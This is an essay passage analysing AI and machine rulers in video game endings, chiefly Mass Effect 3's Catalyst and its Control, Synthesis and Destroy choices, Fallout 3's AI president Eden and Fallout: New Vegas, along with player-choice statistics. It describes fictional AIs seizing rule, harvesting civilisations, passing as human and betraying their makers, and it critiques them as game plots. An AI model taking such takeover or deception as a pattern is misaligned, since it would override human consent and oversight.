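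Several readers asked why Wark hadn't used the first game, which was better and had more players. Wark agreed that it was better but preferred to use the sequel because "in some ways it doesn't quite work". Wark thought the sequel raised a structural problem without quite solving it, and that there was already enough celebratory writing about the original.

Another reader, who had finished the first game several times but hardly played the sequel, suspected Wark of reading too much into it. He argued that designers want to entertain a large audience, and that a reasonable designer won't include more theory than that requires. Wark answered that "The pattern is in the material whether the designers want it there or not." That is a good defence of the two axes, which don't depend on what anyone at Ion Storm intended. It is less useful for learning what players believe, because someone who plays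 for entertainment may pick an ending to see what it looks like. The game even rewards this curiosity with a secret ending, in which the whole cast goes dancing, if the player carries a flag to a particular toilet and flushes it.

PC Gamer focuses more on what the designers wanted. In its reading, Ion Storm gave Tong's plan a thumbs down, the Illuminati a thumb sideways, and Denton's universal link, which seems to produce a perfect society without drawbacks, "A big thumbs up". Warren Spector, who supervised the sequel, had described it differently in an interview just before its release, quoted in Slashdot's *Deus Ex's Invisible War*: "There are no happy endings. There is no easy answer." The draft script is closer to Spector's description, since Alex raises sharp objections and Denton dodges them. But the player can have Alex leave that conversation at three points, the first before Denton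 has explained his principles. A player who left then and later chose ApostleCorp would see the healed world without having heard much of the case against it.

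## Who rules after Control and Synthesis in Mass Effect 3?

In *Mass Effect 3*, unlike *Deus Ex*, a machine has held power for ages before the hero must choose. The Catalyst uses the Reapers to control how long each civilisation lasts. Its makers built it to bring peace between organic and synthetic life, and it believes it is still doing so. It also tells Shepard how to replace it.

### The guardian already in office

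BioWare explained the Catalyst's origin in *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*, an add-on released in August 2012. Shepard dives into an alien ocean and meets a Leviathan, a descendant of the species that once ruled the galaxy by controlling other species' minds. The Leviathan says that the lesser species served and "were cared for", but kept building machines that destroyed them. It explains that "Tribute does not flow from a dead race", so the Leviathans built an intelligence "with the mandate to preserve life at any cost".

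This intelligence studied how civilisations develop, sent out an army of pawns to collect data, and then attacked its makers without warning and turned them into Harbinger, the first Reaper. Shepard asks why the Leviathans built such a machine after watching machines kill everybody else. Leviathan answers that they expected the intelligence to be "simply another tool", as every creature and nation they discovered had become, and still denies that they made a mistake.

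The mandate allowed any method and left open what counts as preserving life. The Catalyst counts a civilisation as preserved once a Reaper contains its people's bodies and knowledge. When Shepard says that people would rather keep their own form, the Catalyst replies that they can't. Daedalus made a similar mistake in *Deus Ex*, but that one got the hero out of a cell. A player who has finished the add-on can have Shepard accuse the Catalyst of betraying its makers. It answers that its makers never understood they were part of the problem.

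The Catalyst justifies the harvest by predicting that synthetics will eventually destroy all organic life. It argues that organic people build synthetics to improve their lives, but the improvements run out unless the machines can evolve. Machines that evolve surpass their makers, and conflict follows. The Catalyst prevents the destruction of all organic life by harvesting the advanced civilisations and leaving the younger ones alone.

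The Leviathans' history gives the prediction some support, since their subjects did keep dying this way. But those subjects lived under mind control, and the harvest has since stopped each experiment before anyone could see how it would end. The player may also have evidence against the prediction. The geth are networked machines that rebelled against the quarians, who built them, and Shepard can make peace between the two. Game Revolution's *Mass Effect 3 Extended Cut Review* regrets that Shepard can't mention this, and guesses that the Catalyst would call the peace a temporary truce. It probably would, but it could dismiss any peace that way, however long it lasted.

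By the five tests for a ruler, the Catalyst is competent, means well by its own standards and has been more constant than any human government. Its constancy has made matters worse because nobody could correct it. It won't admit that the Reapers are at war, and compares them to a fire, which burns by nature and can't be held to account.

Shepard's arrival convinces the Catalyst that its solution won't work any more. The allied species have built the Crucible, an enormous device whose design earlier civilisations passed down and improved, and have attached it to the Citadel, the space station that the Catalyst calls home. According to the Catalyst, the Crucible has created new possibilities, but Shepard must carry one out.

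The Catalyst, the AI that controls the Reapers, describes the options for what will replace its rule. It does so fairly openly, since it first offers Destroy, which would kill it. But it adds that the peace after Destroy won't last, admits that it doesn't look forward to being replaced under Control, and calls Synthesis "the ideal solution".

### What the war score unlocks

A military score called Effective Military Strength decides the player's options. The original game calculated it by multiplying the total value of Shepard's allies and resources by a readiness percentage. RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide* gives the example of a total of 5,000, which counts as 2,500 at 50% readiness. Players could raise their readiness through multiplayer matches and other side activities. The Legendary Edition, BioWare's 2021 remaster of the trilogy, dropped the percentage and displays larger numbers.

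The Mass Effect Wiki, written by fans, lists these minimum scores:

| What the score makes possible | Original game | Extended Cut | Legendary Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between Destroy and Control | 1,750 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Destroy and Control without physical damage to the galaxy | 2,650 | 2,650 | 5,200 |
| Synthesis | 2,800 | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| A last scene in which Shepard survives Destroy | 4,000 | 3,100 | 7,400 |

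In the original game, the scene of Shepard's survival required 5,000 points if the player had let Admiral Anderson, Shepard's mentor, get shot. The two guides disagree about the Legendary Edition. RPG Site recommends 7,800 to be safe, while the Mass Effect Wiki says Anderson's fate doesn't matter in that version.

Most players below the lowest score in the table get only one option. It is Destroy if Shepard destroyed the base of the Collectors, servants of the Reapers, at the end of *Mass Effect 2*, and Control if Shepard saved it for study. In RPG Site's view, only an exceptionally botched playthrough ends this way, so most players could at least choose between killing the Reapers and commanding them.

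Synthesis was harder to reach. At 50% readiness, a player of the original game needed a total of 5,600, and some people who never played multiplayer may not have been offered it. Its late place in the table also makes it look like a reward, but Destroy has a reward at a still higher score, where Shepard survives. Players who worked towards that scene may have wanted to save a favourite character and have no opinion about machines in government.

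### Destroy and the peoples it leaves out

To choose Destroy, Shepard walks to the right and shoots a power conduit. The blast kills the Reapers, the geth and EDI, who is the ship's AI and a member of the crew. It also damages the mass relays, the network used to travel between distant stars. If the player's score is good, the Catalyst expects survivors to repair their technology without much difficulty. If the score is bad, it warns that few organics will survive the blast and even fewer will survive the days after it.

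Admiral Hackett, who commands the human fleet, narrates what follows. He calls the victory the work of every civilisation on every world, and says that together they can rebuild what they lost. The game scholar Jesper Juul quotes the speech at length in *Why You should Never Ask for a New Ending* and finds the writing "sort of terrible". Even so, this ending comes closer than the others to depicting self-government. Nobody takes over from the Catalyst, and the old governments carry on with whatever right to rule they had before the war.

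Hackett does not mention the geth in his speech after Destroy. If Shepard had made peace between them and the quarians, the epilogue shows the quarians alone on Rannoch, the planet the two peoples were going to share. RPG Site calls the choice "a terrible act of genocide in a sense", though the words "in a sense" seem unnecessary if the geth are people, as much of the trilogy encourages players to think. Destroy frees the organic peoples from a machine ruler but kills the geth, an ally that nobody consulted. Players can therefore reject it for the sake of the geth without favoring machine rule.

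### One office, two Shepards

To choose Control, Shepard takes hold of a terminal. The Catalyst explains that Shepard's body will dissolve but that thoughts and memories will continue, and that the Reapers will be "yours to control and direct as you see fit". The Reapers then leave Earth, repair the relays and help to rebuild. In the epilogue, they stand guard over a restored London. If there was peace on Rannoch, the quarians have a new city and the geth are building their own, apparently with the Reapers' help. This is much better than Destroy, at least for the geth.

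Shepard narrates the Control ending, and the speech depends on how the player has behaved. The trilogy keeps two moral scores, Paragon for conciliatory conduct and Renegade for ruthless conduct. A Paragon Shepard intends to be a guardian who protects and serves the galaxy's civilisations, while a Renegade Shepard intends to be the strong leader that the galaxy supposedly needs.

The speech also changes with the fate of the krogan, a warlike species. Other species had infected them with the genophage, which leaves them with very few children, and Shepard can either cure it or secretly sabotage the cure. Their leader is Wrex, who is shrewd and fairly patient, or Wreav, who wants revenge. This makes six versions of the new ruler's programme:

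| What happened to the krogan | Paragon Shepard promises | Renegade Shepard promises |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard cured them and Wrex leads | Hope for the many, and a voice for all in their future | To right the wrongs of the past and give the weak a voice |
| Shepard cured them and Wreav leads | A voice for people too weak to speak for themselves | That nobody will fear or revile the strongest for their strength |
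| Shepard sabotaged the cure | A chance for peace, in which past mistakes can mend of their own accord | A powerful leader who will end the bickering of the many |

The Reapers obey the ruler in all six versions. No law or council limits what the Renegade can do with the fleet or would hold the Paragon to a promise. The "bickering of the many" sounds much like the democratic struggle that Denton defended to Helios at Area 51. Only one version promises everybody a voice, and that ruler could withdraw the promise the next day. The moral scores don't perfectly predict each ruler's programme either, since the Renegade with Wrex and the Paragon with Wreav both promise to speak up for the weak.

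Players know which Shepard they have built, so Control is a more comfortable choice for them than for anyone living under the result. Two players who choose it may also install very different governments, but they would appear to agree in a tally of endings.

A Paragon Shepard might never pass a law. The epilogue leaves the quarians and the geth to build their own cities, and other peoples seem to keep their own governments, so this could be a much lighter form of rule than Helios planned. But those governments would rule only with Shepard's permission. If one of them wanted to do something Shepard thought dangerous, the Reapers would stop it, and everyone would know that in advance.

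Game Revolution responds to the common complaint that absolute power would eventually corrupt Shepard. It argues that this assumes Shepard is still human, and that at worst Shepard might become another version of the Catalyst. That would be a very bad outcome, because the Catalyst also began with a good purpose, and getting rid of it took the fleets of the whole galaxy and a device that many civilisations had worked on.

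Helios wanted Denton because it lacked human understanding. The new ruler would start with a human being's memories, but drift is a particular worry because it would then spend centuries without the company that formed them. The Catalyst warns Shepard that "Your connection to your kind will be lost", although Shepard will remain aware that they exist. Shepard promises to watch over old friends, but they will die, and watching people is a poor substitute for hearing them disagree.

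The fate of the Illusive Man is another warning. He leads Cerberus, an organisation that puts human interests above everyone else's, and he has insisted throughout the game that humanity should control the Reapers. Shepard remarks that he was right. The Catalyst agrees, but says he could never have done it "because we already controlled him". The Reapers can slowly bend organic minds through a process called indoctrination, which its victims don't notice. Shepard has only the Catalyst's word for being in a better position, which is partly why some fans decided that the scene was a trick. The epilogue confirms what the Catalyst said, but Shepard has to choose without seeing it.

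### Does anybody rule after Synthesis?

In Synthesis, Shepard jumps into the Crucible's energy, which breaks down Shepard's body and spreads the Crucible's effects through the galaxy. Organic beings become fully integrated with synthetic technology, and synthetics come to understand organic beings. EDI survives and narrates the ending. The Reapers rebuild the relays of their own accord and share the knowledge of the civilisations they harvested. EDI thinks people may one day transcend death.

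Nobody gives orders in the Synthesis epilogue. The Catalyst has no successor, and no AI like Helios consults everyone's mind and makes laws. Synthesis would have ended machine rule if the Reapers had disbanded, but they remain far stronger than anyone else. They now help because they want to, and nobody could make them continue. The Catalyst may also survive, since it told Shepard that it embodies the collective intelligence of all the Reapers and that the civilisations stored in them "will be connected to all of us".

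Synthesis leaves no visible ruler, but Shepard's choice is itself an act of rule, imposed once on everybody. It is hard to tell how far the change reaches into people's minds. If the krogan are cured and Wreav leads them, the epilogue normally shows them assembling an army. After Synthesis, he seems to abandon his plans for revenge, and the krogan rebuild their civilisation instead. He may now understand his old enemies, or the change may have removed his anger, in which case Shepard has overruled him more thoroughly than any police force could. ApostleCorp's plan in *Invisible War* raised the same doubt about people who welcome a change after it has altered their judgement.

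The Catalyst's case for Synthesis oddly neglects consent. When Shepard asks why it didn't do this sooner, it answers that it tried something similar, which failed because organics weren't ready, and that nobody can force such a thing. Then it says, "You are ready. And you may choose it." The first "you" has to mean organic life in general, but only Shepard, one wounded soldier, gets to choose.

A player can have Shepard object that Synthesis would change everyone and that no one person can decide that. "Why not?" the Catalyst asks, and points out that synthetics are already part of Shepard. Surgeons did rebuild Shepard with many implants, but that has no bearing on someone who has none and doesn't want any. The Catalyst also says Synthesis is inevitable, now that it knows Synthesis is possible. If so, Shepard doesn't need to impose it today, and could stop the harvest by other means and let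 people adopt Synthesis when they liked.

### Refusing all of them

In the original release, a player who rejected the three options could only stand still. After two minutes, the Reapers destroyed the Crucible and the game displayed a message that the mission had failed. The Extended Cut turned refusal into an ending, which players reach by rejecting the options in conversation or by shooting at the Catalyst.

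If Shepard refuses in words, the speech is about fighting for "the right to choose our own fate" and dying free. The Catalyst answers, "So be it. The cycle continues." The scene moves to an underground chamber in the distant future, where Liara T'Soni, an archaeologist and one of Shepard's companions, explains in a recording that her people fought the Reapers and lost. She had buried records of the war on several planets. Later still, a storyteller tells a child that those who came before "fought a terrible war so we wouldn't have to".

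If Shepard refuses to choose, the Catalyst keeps its power for at least one more harvest, and every advanced civilisation of Shepard's time dies. Their successors live in peace, but the ending doesn't reveal how they stopped the Reapers or who governs them. Liara's records include blueprints of the Crucible, so the successors may have built and used it, and somebody may have had to make the choice that Shepard refused.

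Refusal decides everyone's future far more harshly than Control would, even though it sounds democratic for Shepard to decline to make that decision alone. If the people of the galaxy could have voted between a Paragon Shepard and extermination, surely most would have chosen Shepard. That preference wouldn't give Shepard a right to rule, since agreement under threat of death is hardly consent, but it is a good reason not to choose death on their behalf.

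The choice also counts as a defeat in the game's reward system. RPG Site describes it as technically a game over, and the Mass Effect Wiki says it doesn't unlock the achievements players otherwise earn for finishing the game. A player who thinks nobody should have the Catalyst's role can express that view only by losing the war or killing the geth.

### No right answer, and an earlier version

Chris Hepler, one of the game's writers, considers the lack of a morally clean option a strength of the ending, although he also found much of the fans' criticism legitimate. He told TheGamer that the project's leads wanted a big decision affecting the whole galaxy, and that none of the three main choices is "perfectly moral" or right for everyone. After Destroy, conflict between organic beings and AI may return; Control in effect rewards the Reapers; and Synthesis "basically violates the entire galaxy's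 bodily autonomy without consent".

Surprisingly, Hepler's objection to Control is that the Reapers get off lightly. This is a complaint about justice for past crimes, and he doesn't mention that one soldier becomes the unelected commander of an invincible fleet. Of the three flaws he lists, only the one in Synthesis concerns consent. Some players may also have worried more about what the Reapers deserved than about who would be in charge afterwards.

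In Hepler's own ending, the Crucible would have emitted a burst of radiation that was deadly near heavy metals but harmless to carbon-based bodies at a safe distance. It would have killed the Reapers and spared most civilians, but Shepard would have died because of the implants. This ending involved no choice of ruler, and Hepler never pitched it. The leads had approved Destroy, Control and Synthesis before he finished the second of three encyclopedia entries meant to set it up.

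PC Gamer's *One early idea for Mass Effect 3's ending involved a reaper god* reports an interview in which animation director Dave Wilkinson described an earlier form of the three options. In his version, based on notes by project lead Casey Hudson, Shepard plugged into the Citadel, entered a virtual world and met a Reaper queen. The queen had told the other Reapers that their cycle of destruction couldn't last and that they needed to evolve, but they had locked her up and stopped listening.

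Players might have had more reason to trust an imprisoned queen's advice than the Catalyst's, because she had opposed the harvest and suffered for it, though she would also have had an interest in getting out. She proposed to combine the best parts of herself and Shepard and send them out to change everything. This early version of Synthesis was "the ending everybody could get". In the finished game, Synthesis became the hardest of the three endings to unlock, which PC Gamer takes as a sign that BioWare had come to present it as the best.

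Control was the Paragon option in this draft. In Wilkinson's summary, Shepard believes they are so awesome that "I'll use them for the right reasons", and then becomes "the big King Reaper". This is an unkind but roughly accurate summary of the case for benevolent dictatorship. The finished game lets Renegades choose Control too, but still marks it in blue, the series' colour for Paragon, and marks Destroy in red, the colour for Renegade. A player who had chosen blue options for three games might have picked Control because of its colour.

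Destroy was the Renegade option. Shepard blew up the Citadel and the explosion wiped out Earth, but other synthetic life survived, including the geth, whose deaths make Destroy so hard to defend in the finished game. Players who distrusted the Reapers would have had to sacrifice Earth to get rid of them.

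## How do other games change the offer?

In the Helios and Control endings, the player's hero becomes part of the ruler. In *Fallout 3*, by contrast, the hero only visits the machine's office, while in *Heart of the Machine* the player is the machine from the first turn.

### A president nobody elected

The *Fallout* series is set in the United States after a nuclear war in 2077. In *Fallout 3*, which Bethesda released in 2008, the player explores the ruins around Washington, D.C., two hundred years later. On the radio, a genial speaker who calls himself President John Henry Eden reminisces about a boyhood in Kentucky with a dog called Honey. He keeps promising to put the country right, reopen the schools and bring back baseball. Eden's followers are the Enclave, a remnant of the old federal government.

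According to The Vault's *John Henry Eden*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, Eden is a computer that the government installed in a bunker called Raven Rock to run the building and relay messages. After the war, it slowly became self-aware, studied the presidents and built a personality from the ones it thought greatest. When the Enclave lost its previous headquarters, Eden became president.

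*From Deep Blue to Blade Runner* (2017), a study of AI in the series, compares talking with Eden to a prolonged Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Eden's success in passing for human undermines any consent it wins, because listeners who warmed to its broadcasts, in which it claimed to have owned a dog, were supporting a man who didn't exist. Helios doesn't pretend to be human.

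Eden wants the player to put a modified virus into a water purifier. The virus would kill anyone with mutations, which after two centuries of radiation means nearly everyone outside the Enclave and the sealed shelters. Colonel Autumn, who commands Eden's soldiers, would rather win people over with clean water. Eden complains that Autumn has "allowed his humanity to cloud his objectivity". Eden sees Autumn's human understanding as a fault, whereas Helios was looking for that quality.

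Eden can't overrule Autumn because it controls only the machinery of Raven Rock and, as it admits, its human followers have free will. It therefore asks the player to do the poisoning and suggests that the player might replace Autumn as its confidant, a role in which the player would serve Eden without sharing its mind.

The player can also persuade Eden to give up the presidency. *From Deep Blue to Blade Runner* lists the available arguments: Eden isn't human, nobody elected it, and nobody meant it to be conscious. A player with enough scientific skill can also argue that it is an experiment gone wrong. Eden replies that it is perfectly suited to the presidency because, unlike humans, it is infallible. When the player asks how it knows, it cites its programming. The player points out the paradox, and Eden agrees to shut down and destroy the base.

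Players can start this argument by pointing out that Eden was never elected, but they don't win it that way. Eden responds to the objection about its right to rule with a claim about its ability, which it then fails to defend. Even a sound proof of that ability wouldn't have satisfied a follower of Locke. The claim was also doubtful, since in the first *Fallout* (1997), ZAX, another computer of Eden's type, explains that its network deliberately includes a capacity for error, which helps it learn.

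Eden's resignation is a weak model for accountability because it depends on a dictator giving up after losing an argument. If the player neither persuades Eden nor uses a destruct code from Autumn's quarters, Eden keeps broadcasting until a rival army, the Brotherhood of Steel, destroys Raven Rock. Since Eden falls whatever the player does, players' choices can't show how many people would keep an AI president, though few would probably keep this one, given its plans for the water.

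### An autocrat of flesh and blood

In early versions of *Fallout 3*, Eden was going to be the digitised mind of Dick Richardson, a former president of the Enclave. Obsidian Entertainment's *Fallout: New Vegas* (2010) does have a preserved human ruler, although he has kept his body.

Robert House, a robotics tycoon before the war, runs the casino district of New Vegas, the remains of Las Vegas in 2281. According to The Vault's *Robert Edwin House*, he sealed himself in a life-support chamber and wired his brain into his computer network, through which he commands an army of robots called Securitrons. He is about 260 years old and appears to visitors as a face on a screen. He says, "I'm flesh and blood, not silicon," and his is the only mind in the network.

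This makes House a borderline case of machine rule, and so a useful comparison. He has a network, a robot army and a very long life, as an AI ruler might, but his mind is human. A player who rejects him because nobody elected him, or because nobody can dismiss him, has an objection that would apply equally to a king.

House's case rests mainly on his record. In 2065 his projections convinced him that nuclear war would come within fifteen years. It came in twelve, and his defences stopped 68 of the 77 warheads aimed at Las Vegas. A software upgrade might have helped them stop more, but it was due to reach him about twenty hours after the war began. Without it, his system kept crashing and eventually left him in a coma for decades. Even a very competent ruler who depends on computers can therefore be unable to govern for most of a lifetime.

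He openly prefers the term "autocrat", would answer to no board of directors, and tells anyone who wants to see the fate of democracies to "look out the windows". The ruins outside are weaker evidence against democracy than he thinks, because the missiles aimed at his city came from China, which is communist in these games. He also says he has no interest in dictating what people do in private or in being worshipped as a "machine god messiah". If he means it, his rule would intrude less than Denton's plan in *Invisible War* to connect every mind to Helios.

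House also claims to own the district, calling himself its "sole proprietor", which neither Helios nor the Catalyst does. Three local tribes run the casinos as his employees under contracts, one of which forbids cannibalism. The New California Republic, a neighbouring state, has signed a treaty with him. These are agreements of a sort, but they can't bind people who never signed them, and if House wins he extends his control to the outer parts of the city.

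The player, known as the Courier, can help House, kill him or disconnect him from his computers. Opening his chamber for even a second exposes him to contamination that will kill him within a year. The city's residents have no procedure for removing him from power.

The Vault also transcribes the game's closing narration, which calls House's rule "a despotic vision of pre-War glory" and the streets "orderly, efficient, cold". As in the Control ending, the wording depends on how the hero has behaved. A kind Courier has kept the city stable and secure, a Courier with a mixed record has kept it "stable, if not free", and a cruel one has given House complete control over everyone in it. The variation made sense in *Mass Effect 3* because Shepard was becoming the ruler. Here, House presumably rules with the same complete control in all three cases, and a well-behaved player hears a kinder description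 of it.

### The robot that says yes

The Courier can also take House's robots and make New Vegas independent, with the help of a Securitron called Yes Man. Briefly's *Cut Fallout* describes Yes Man as "overtly amenable" and calls the independent ending the closest thing the game has to a good one.

Yes Man doesn't claim any right to rule. The Courier has the final say, so the tests of motive and accountability apply to the Courier. An obedient AI is probably the safest kind for the person giving the orders, but it is less safe for everyone else. Autumn could obstruct Eden's plan because Eden needed human soldiers. A ruler with an obedient robot army needs far fewer people to cooperate, and so escapes one of the few checks that even a dictator normally faces.

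In one version of the narration, the remaining robots can't keep order and anarchy takes over the streets. In the other, part of the robot army quickly ends the disorder, and "Chaos became uncertainty, then acceptance". That acceptance is at most legitimacy in Weber's sense, and it comes after the robots have taken control. A Courier with a good record gets the credit for a "truly free New Vegas", although there is no election in the narration. The Followers of the Apocalypse, who provide medical care, find the independent city more violent than before and have more patients than they can handle.

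The game's director, Josh Sawyer, prefers independence. In an interview that GamesRadar+'s *Fallout* reported in July 2026, he said that handing everything over to an individual like House "feels dangerous". He expects an independent New Vegas to be dysfunctional, bureaucratic and corrupt, but thinks it is worth trying because nobody has yet. His objection to House is good, but it also applies to the Courier, an individual who has just acquired House's army. Players may overlook this because they play the Courier.

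Unlike *Deus Ex*, *New Vegas* lets the player choose an elected government. Hodges (2026), in *Why Fallout*, an article about the continuing argument over the endings, describes the New California Republic, or NCR, as a representative democracy with a senate and an elected president. It gives full citizenship to ghouls and super mutants, two of the groups that Eden's virus was meant to kill. But cattle barons have bought the senate, the army relies on conscripts, and the republic often expands through bloodshed. The people of New Vegas don't vote on joining the republic, and after its victory the NCR negotiates terms to annex them.

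The fourth contender, Caesar's Legion, enslaves much of the population, so choosing House over it reveals little about what players think of him. The NCR is a much better comparison, because players choosing between the two must weigh an efficient autocrat against a shabby democracy.

### Counting the endings of New Vegas

Players earn a different achievement for completing each side's final quest. The Epic Games Store's *Fallout* page gives the share of its players who have each one:

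| Ending | Achievement | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| Independence with Yes Man | No Gods, No Masters | 2% |
| Mr House | All or Nothing | 1% |
| New California Republic | Eureka! | 1% |
| Caesar's Legion | Veni, Vidi, Vici | 0.5% |

Only 44% of these players have completed the opening quest. The four endings add up to 4.5%, so about one in twenty players finished the game, or fewer if some finished it more than once. The percentages are also rounded, so House's 1% could be nearly 1.5%, and the 2% for independence could be only slightly higher.

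Repeat playthroughs make the figures even harder to interpret, because someone who finishes the game four times can count towards all four endings. This inflates the count for every ending, but proportionally most for the least popular ones. Suppose 100 people finish the game, and 50 first choose independence, 30 the NCR, 15 House and 5 the Legion. If a fifth of each group then play the other three endings, the counts rise to 60, 44, 32 and 24. Independence gains a fifth, while House more than doubles and the Legion almost quintuples.

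Players can easily go back and choose a different ending. TrophiesHunter's *Fallout* guide advises those who have finished House's story to reload a save from just before the last battle and collect the independence achievement too. A player who did this would count as having both supported House and overthrown him.

Some first choices aren't political either. In the comments on *Spoiler Warning S5E36*, an episode of a commentary series on the critic Shamus Young's website, one player reports choosing independence because a bug had blocked the NCR's quests. Another, who had played every ending, reached independence the first time by accident after closing off all the other routes. A third had tried every ending except House's, because halfway through the game House always said something so annoying that the player shot him.

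House and the NCR have the same rounded score, so the figures don't show a clear preference for the elected government over the autocrat, though they don't prove that players liked the two equally either.

### Joining the caretakers

*Citizen Sleeper* (2022) again offers a merger, but on a much smaller scale. The hero is a Sleeper, a copy of a human mind in an artificial body, who lives on a run-down space station. Some of the station's abandoned systems have become sentient and work together to help the inhabitants survive. After the hero protects them from a program that wants to delete sentient AI, they invite the hero to join them as a kind of virtual guardian.

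These AIs are caretakers, far from holding final authority over anyone. A critic for TheGamer was tempted to join them because it would have given the hero a purpose and a way to help people, but declined because it felt like a betrayal of self. That objection doesn't depend on whether machines should look after the station, and a player could refuse to merge with Helios for the same reason.

### Playing as the machine

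In *Heart of the Machine*, a strategy game that Arcen Games released in full in March 2026, the player is a newly sentient AI rather than a human hero. The AI sends robots around a huge city and makes itself more intelligent by gathering processing power, partly from human brains (Hafer, 2026, *Artificial Imperium*, a review in PC Gamer's June print issue).

Hafer's PC Gamer review describes benevolent dictatorship from the ruler's side. Several hours into the game, Hafer was sending androids to kill slumlords and moving their tenants into free public housing. Later the AI can connect thousands of people to a simulated world, "voluntarily or otherwise", and use part of their brains' capacity for itself.

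Other powers do resist the AI. Corporate security teams fight it if it steals their secrets, and the company that released it tolerates it only to see whether it's profitable. But the AI can eventually leave for a parallel timeline, take some of its upgrades along and start again in a new city. By default, a final catastrophe strikes each city after 1,000 turns. Hafer hadn't managed to prevent one in more than fifty hours of play, and was often bored with a city well before turn 1,000. A ruler that can abandon its subjects when it loses interest badly fails the test of constancy.

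Almost any new ruler of the city would also look like an improvement. In *Heart of the Machine lets you rule the world (or destroy it)* (Garst, 2025), lead designer Chris McElligott Park says he had to design "the evilest society" he could come up with. If the player blows up a nuclear plant and kills hundreds of thousands of people, the authorities only promise to look into it.

Players of *Heart of the Machine* never have to decide whether to trust the AI, because they already know what it intends. They find out what they would do with its power, or what amuses them. Hafer felt free to try some of the more evil options just to see what would happen. A player could also spend fifty hours housing the poor and still not want to live under an AI that did the same.

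The rulers and caretakers in these four games compare as follows:

| Game | Who would rule | What justifies it | Who consents | How the ruler can be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fallout 3* | President Eden, an AI | Claimed infallibility and the legacy of past presidents | The Enclave's members obey, but Autumn rebels; nobody voted | By argument, a destruct code or an attack on its base |
| *Fallout: New Vegas*, House | A human wired to a computer network, with a robot army | His record, his foresight and his ownership of the casino district | The casino tribes by contract and the NCR by treaty; other residents have no say | The Courier can kill or disconnect him |
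| *Fallout: New Vegas*, independence | The Courier, with an obedient AI and House's robots | Freedom from House, the NCR and the Legion | Nobody votes; acceptance may come afterwards | The ending provides no procedure |
| *Citizen Sleeper* | Nobody; sentient systems act as caretakers, and the hero may join them | They help the inhabitants survive | The hero agrees to join | A hostile program tries to delete them |
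| *Heart of the Machine* | The player, as an AI | Whatever the player chooses, such as housing the poor | Some people may volunteer their brains; the AI can take others by force | Opponents can fight it, but it can move to another timeline |

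## Which endings do players choose?

More players of *Mass Effect 3* destroyed the Reapers than chose any other ending. The only official figures come from a graphic that BioWare published on 7 November 2021, the series' annual fan day, with its blog post *Happy N7 Day 2021!* They cover the Legendary Edition. Dygas (2021), in *Player Choices in Mass Effect*, reports all four:

| Ending | Share | Who holds power afterwards |
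|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 45% | The existing governments |
| Synthesis | 30% | No visible ruler, though the Reapers remain |
| Control | 17% | An AI made from Shepard's mind |
| Refusal | 8% | The Catalyst, for at least one more harvest |

BioWare had left the endings out of two earlier releases of player statistics. *Two Thirds of You Played Mass Effect 3 as a Paragon* (Totilo, 2013) reported that the studio showed the first set at the PAX East fan convention in March 2013. It covered the heroes people built, the companions they favoured and a few big decisions. According to *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers* (Petitte), players had spent 88.3 million hours on the story, and 92% had cured the krogan of the genophage. But Lowdown Blog's *The Geth are More Popular Than the Quarians and Other Mass Effect* (2013) pointed out that BioWare gave neither the completion rate nor the endings, "for obvious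 reasons", presumably a reference to the protests over the endings a year earlier. The second release, in July 2021, covered the Legendary Edition, and Kotaku's *Everyone Makes The Same Choices In Mass Effect, Apparently* noted that the endings were missing again.

BioWare never published figures on which endings players chose in 2012, when the endings were new. Its owner, EA, closed the studio in October 2026, so the figures may never come out.

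### Three ways to add up the same numbers

Destroy, the "red" ending, was chosen by 45% of players, so Push Square was wrong to report that "Most players chose the 'red' ending". Slightly more players, 47%, chose Control or Synthesis, which both let the Reapers live. That total doesn't measure support for machine rule, because only Control installs a ruler, and about one player in six (17%) chose it.

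Refusal is hard to classify. It leaves the Catalyst in power, so if endings are counted by outcome, a machine still has final authority in 25% of them. But a player who has Shepard give a speech about dying free is hardly endorsing the Catalyst's rule. Destroy and Synthesis make up the other 75%, and both remove the Catalyst from power without naming a successor. This doesn't show that the players who chose them were rejecting machine rule, because many may have been thinking about the geth or about keeping Shepard alive.

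I would put most weight on the 17% who chose Control, though that figure measures support for one particular ruler. It is low, considering that Control has the Paragon colour and most people play Paragon. In the 2013 statistics, 64.5% of players did (Webber, 2013, *Mass Effect 3 Infographic Reveals Some Surprising Player Choices*). If players had simply followed the colour they were used to, Control would have won easily. Some of the 17% may have done so, but most Paragon players evidently didn't.

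The ending also divided players far more than the other big decisions did. In the July 2021 data that Kotaku reported, 96% cured the genophage, 94% kept the krogan Wrex alive through a dangerous confrontation, and 93% spared the queen of the rachni, another alien species. When *Mass Effect* offers a kind option with no obvious downside, nearly all players take it. None of the endings offers that, and no single ending drew half of the players.

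Some fans still wanted BioWare to make Destroy the official ending and build the next game on it, but the studio decided against this. In *New Mass Effect 5 Leak Explains How It Was Going To Deal* (2026), Kotaku's Kenneth Shepard described a leaked plan for the sequel. Kotaku could not verify the leaker's role, but a separate source told the site that the information was accurate. The story would have taken place 600 years later and allowed for all three main endings. The Reapers that survived Control would have become "outdated tech", and cybernetic implants would have become so common that Synthesis had only brought people to the same point sooner.

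Catherynne Valente, a novelist who worked on the cancelled game, defended the general approach in a question-and-answer session reported in November (Kenneth Shepard, *Mass Effect*, 2026). "I feel as strongly about Synthesis as others do about Destroy," she wrote, and she doubted that any single solution could satisfy everyone. The figures support her, since making Destroy official would have overruled more than half of the recorded choices. The drawback of the leaked plan was that, with the Reapers obsolete, the ruler whom Control players installed could no longer make anyone obey, so the sequel would have avoided showing whether centuries of machine rule had turned out well.

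### Saving the geth and then killing them

Destroy kills the geth, but BioWare hasn't published how many of the players who chose it had earlier saved them. Its two releases from 2021 are enough to calculate a rough minimum.

The player settles the war between the geth and the quarians before the ending. According to the July figures in AIPT's *Almost all of you played a paragon Shepard in Mass Effect*, 80% of players made peace, 11% sided with the geth and 9% with the quarians. The geth therefore survived the war for 91% of players.

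Suppose that the July and November figures describe the same 100 people. Nine of them let the geth die in the war, and 45 later chose Destroy. Even if all nine are among the 45, that leaves 36 who saved the geth and then chose the ending that kills them. The general rule is that two groups must overlap by at least their sum minus the whole:

91 + 45 − 100 = 36

The true number could be anywhere from 36 to 45. On this assumption, at least four in five Destroy players killed a people they had saved.

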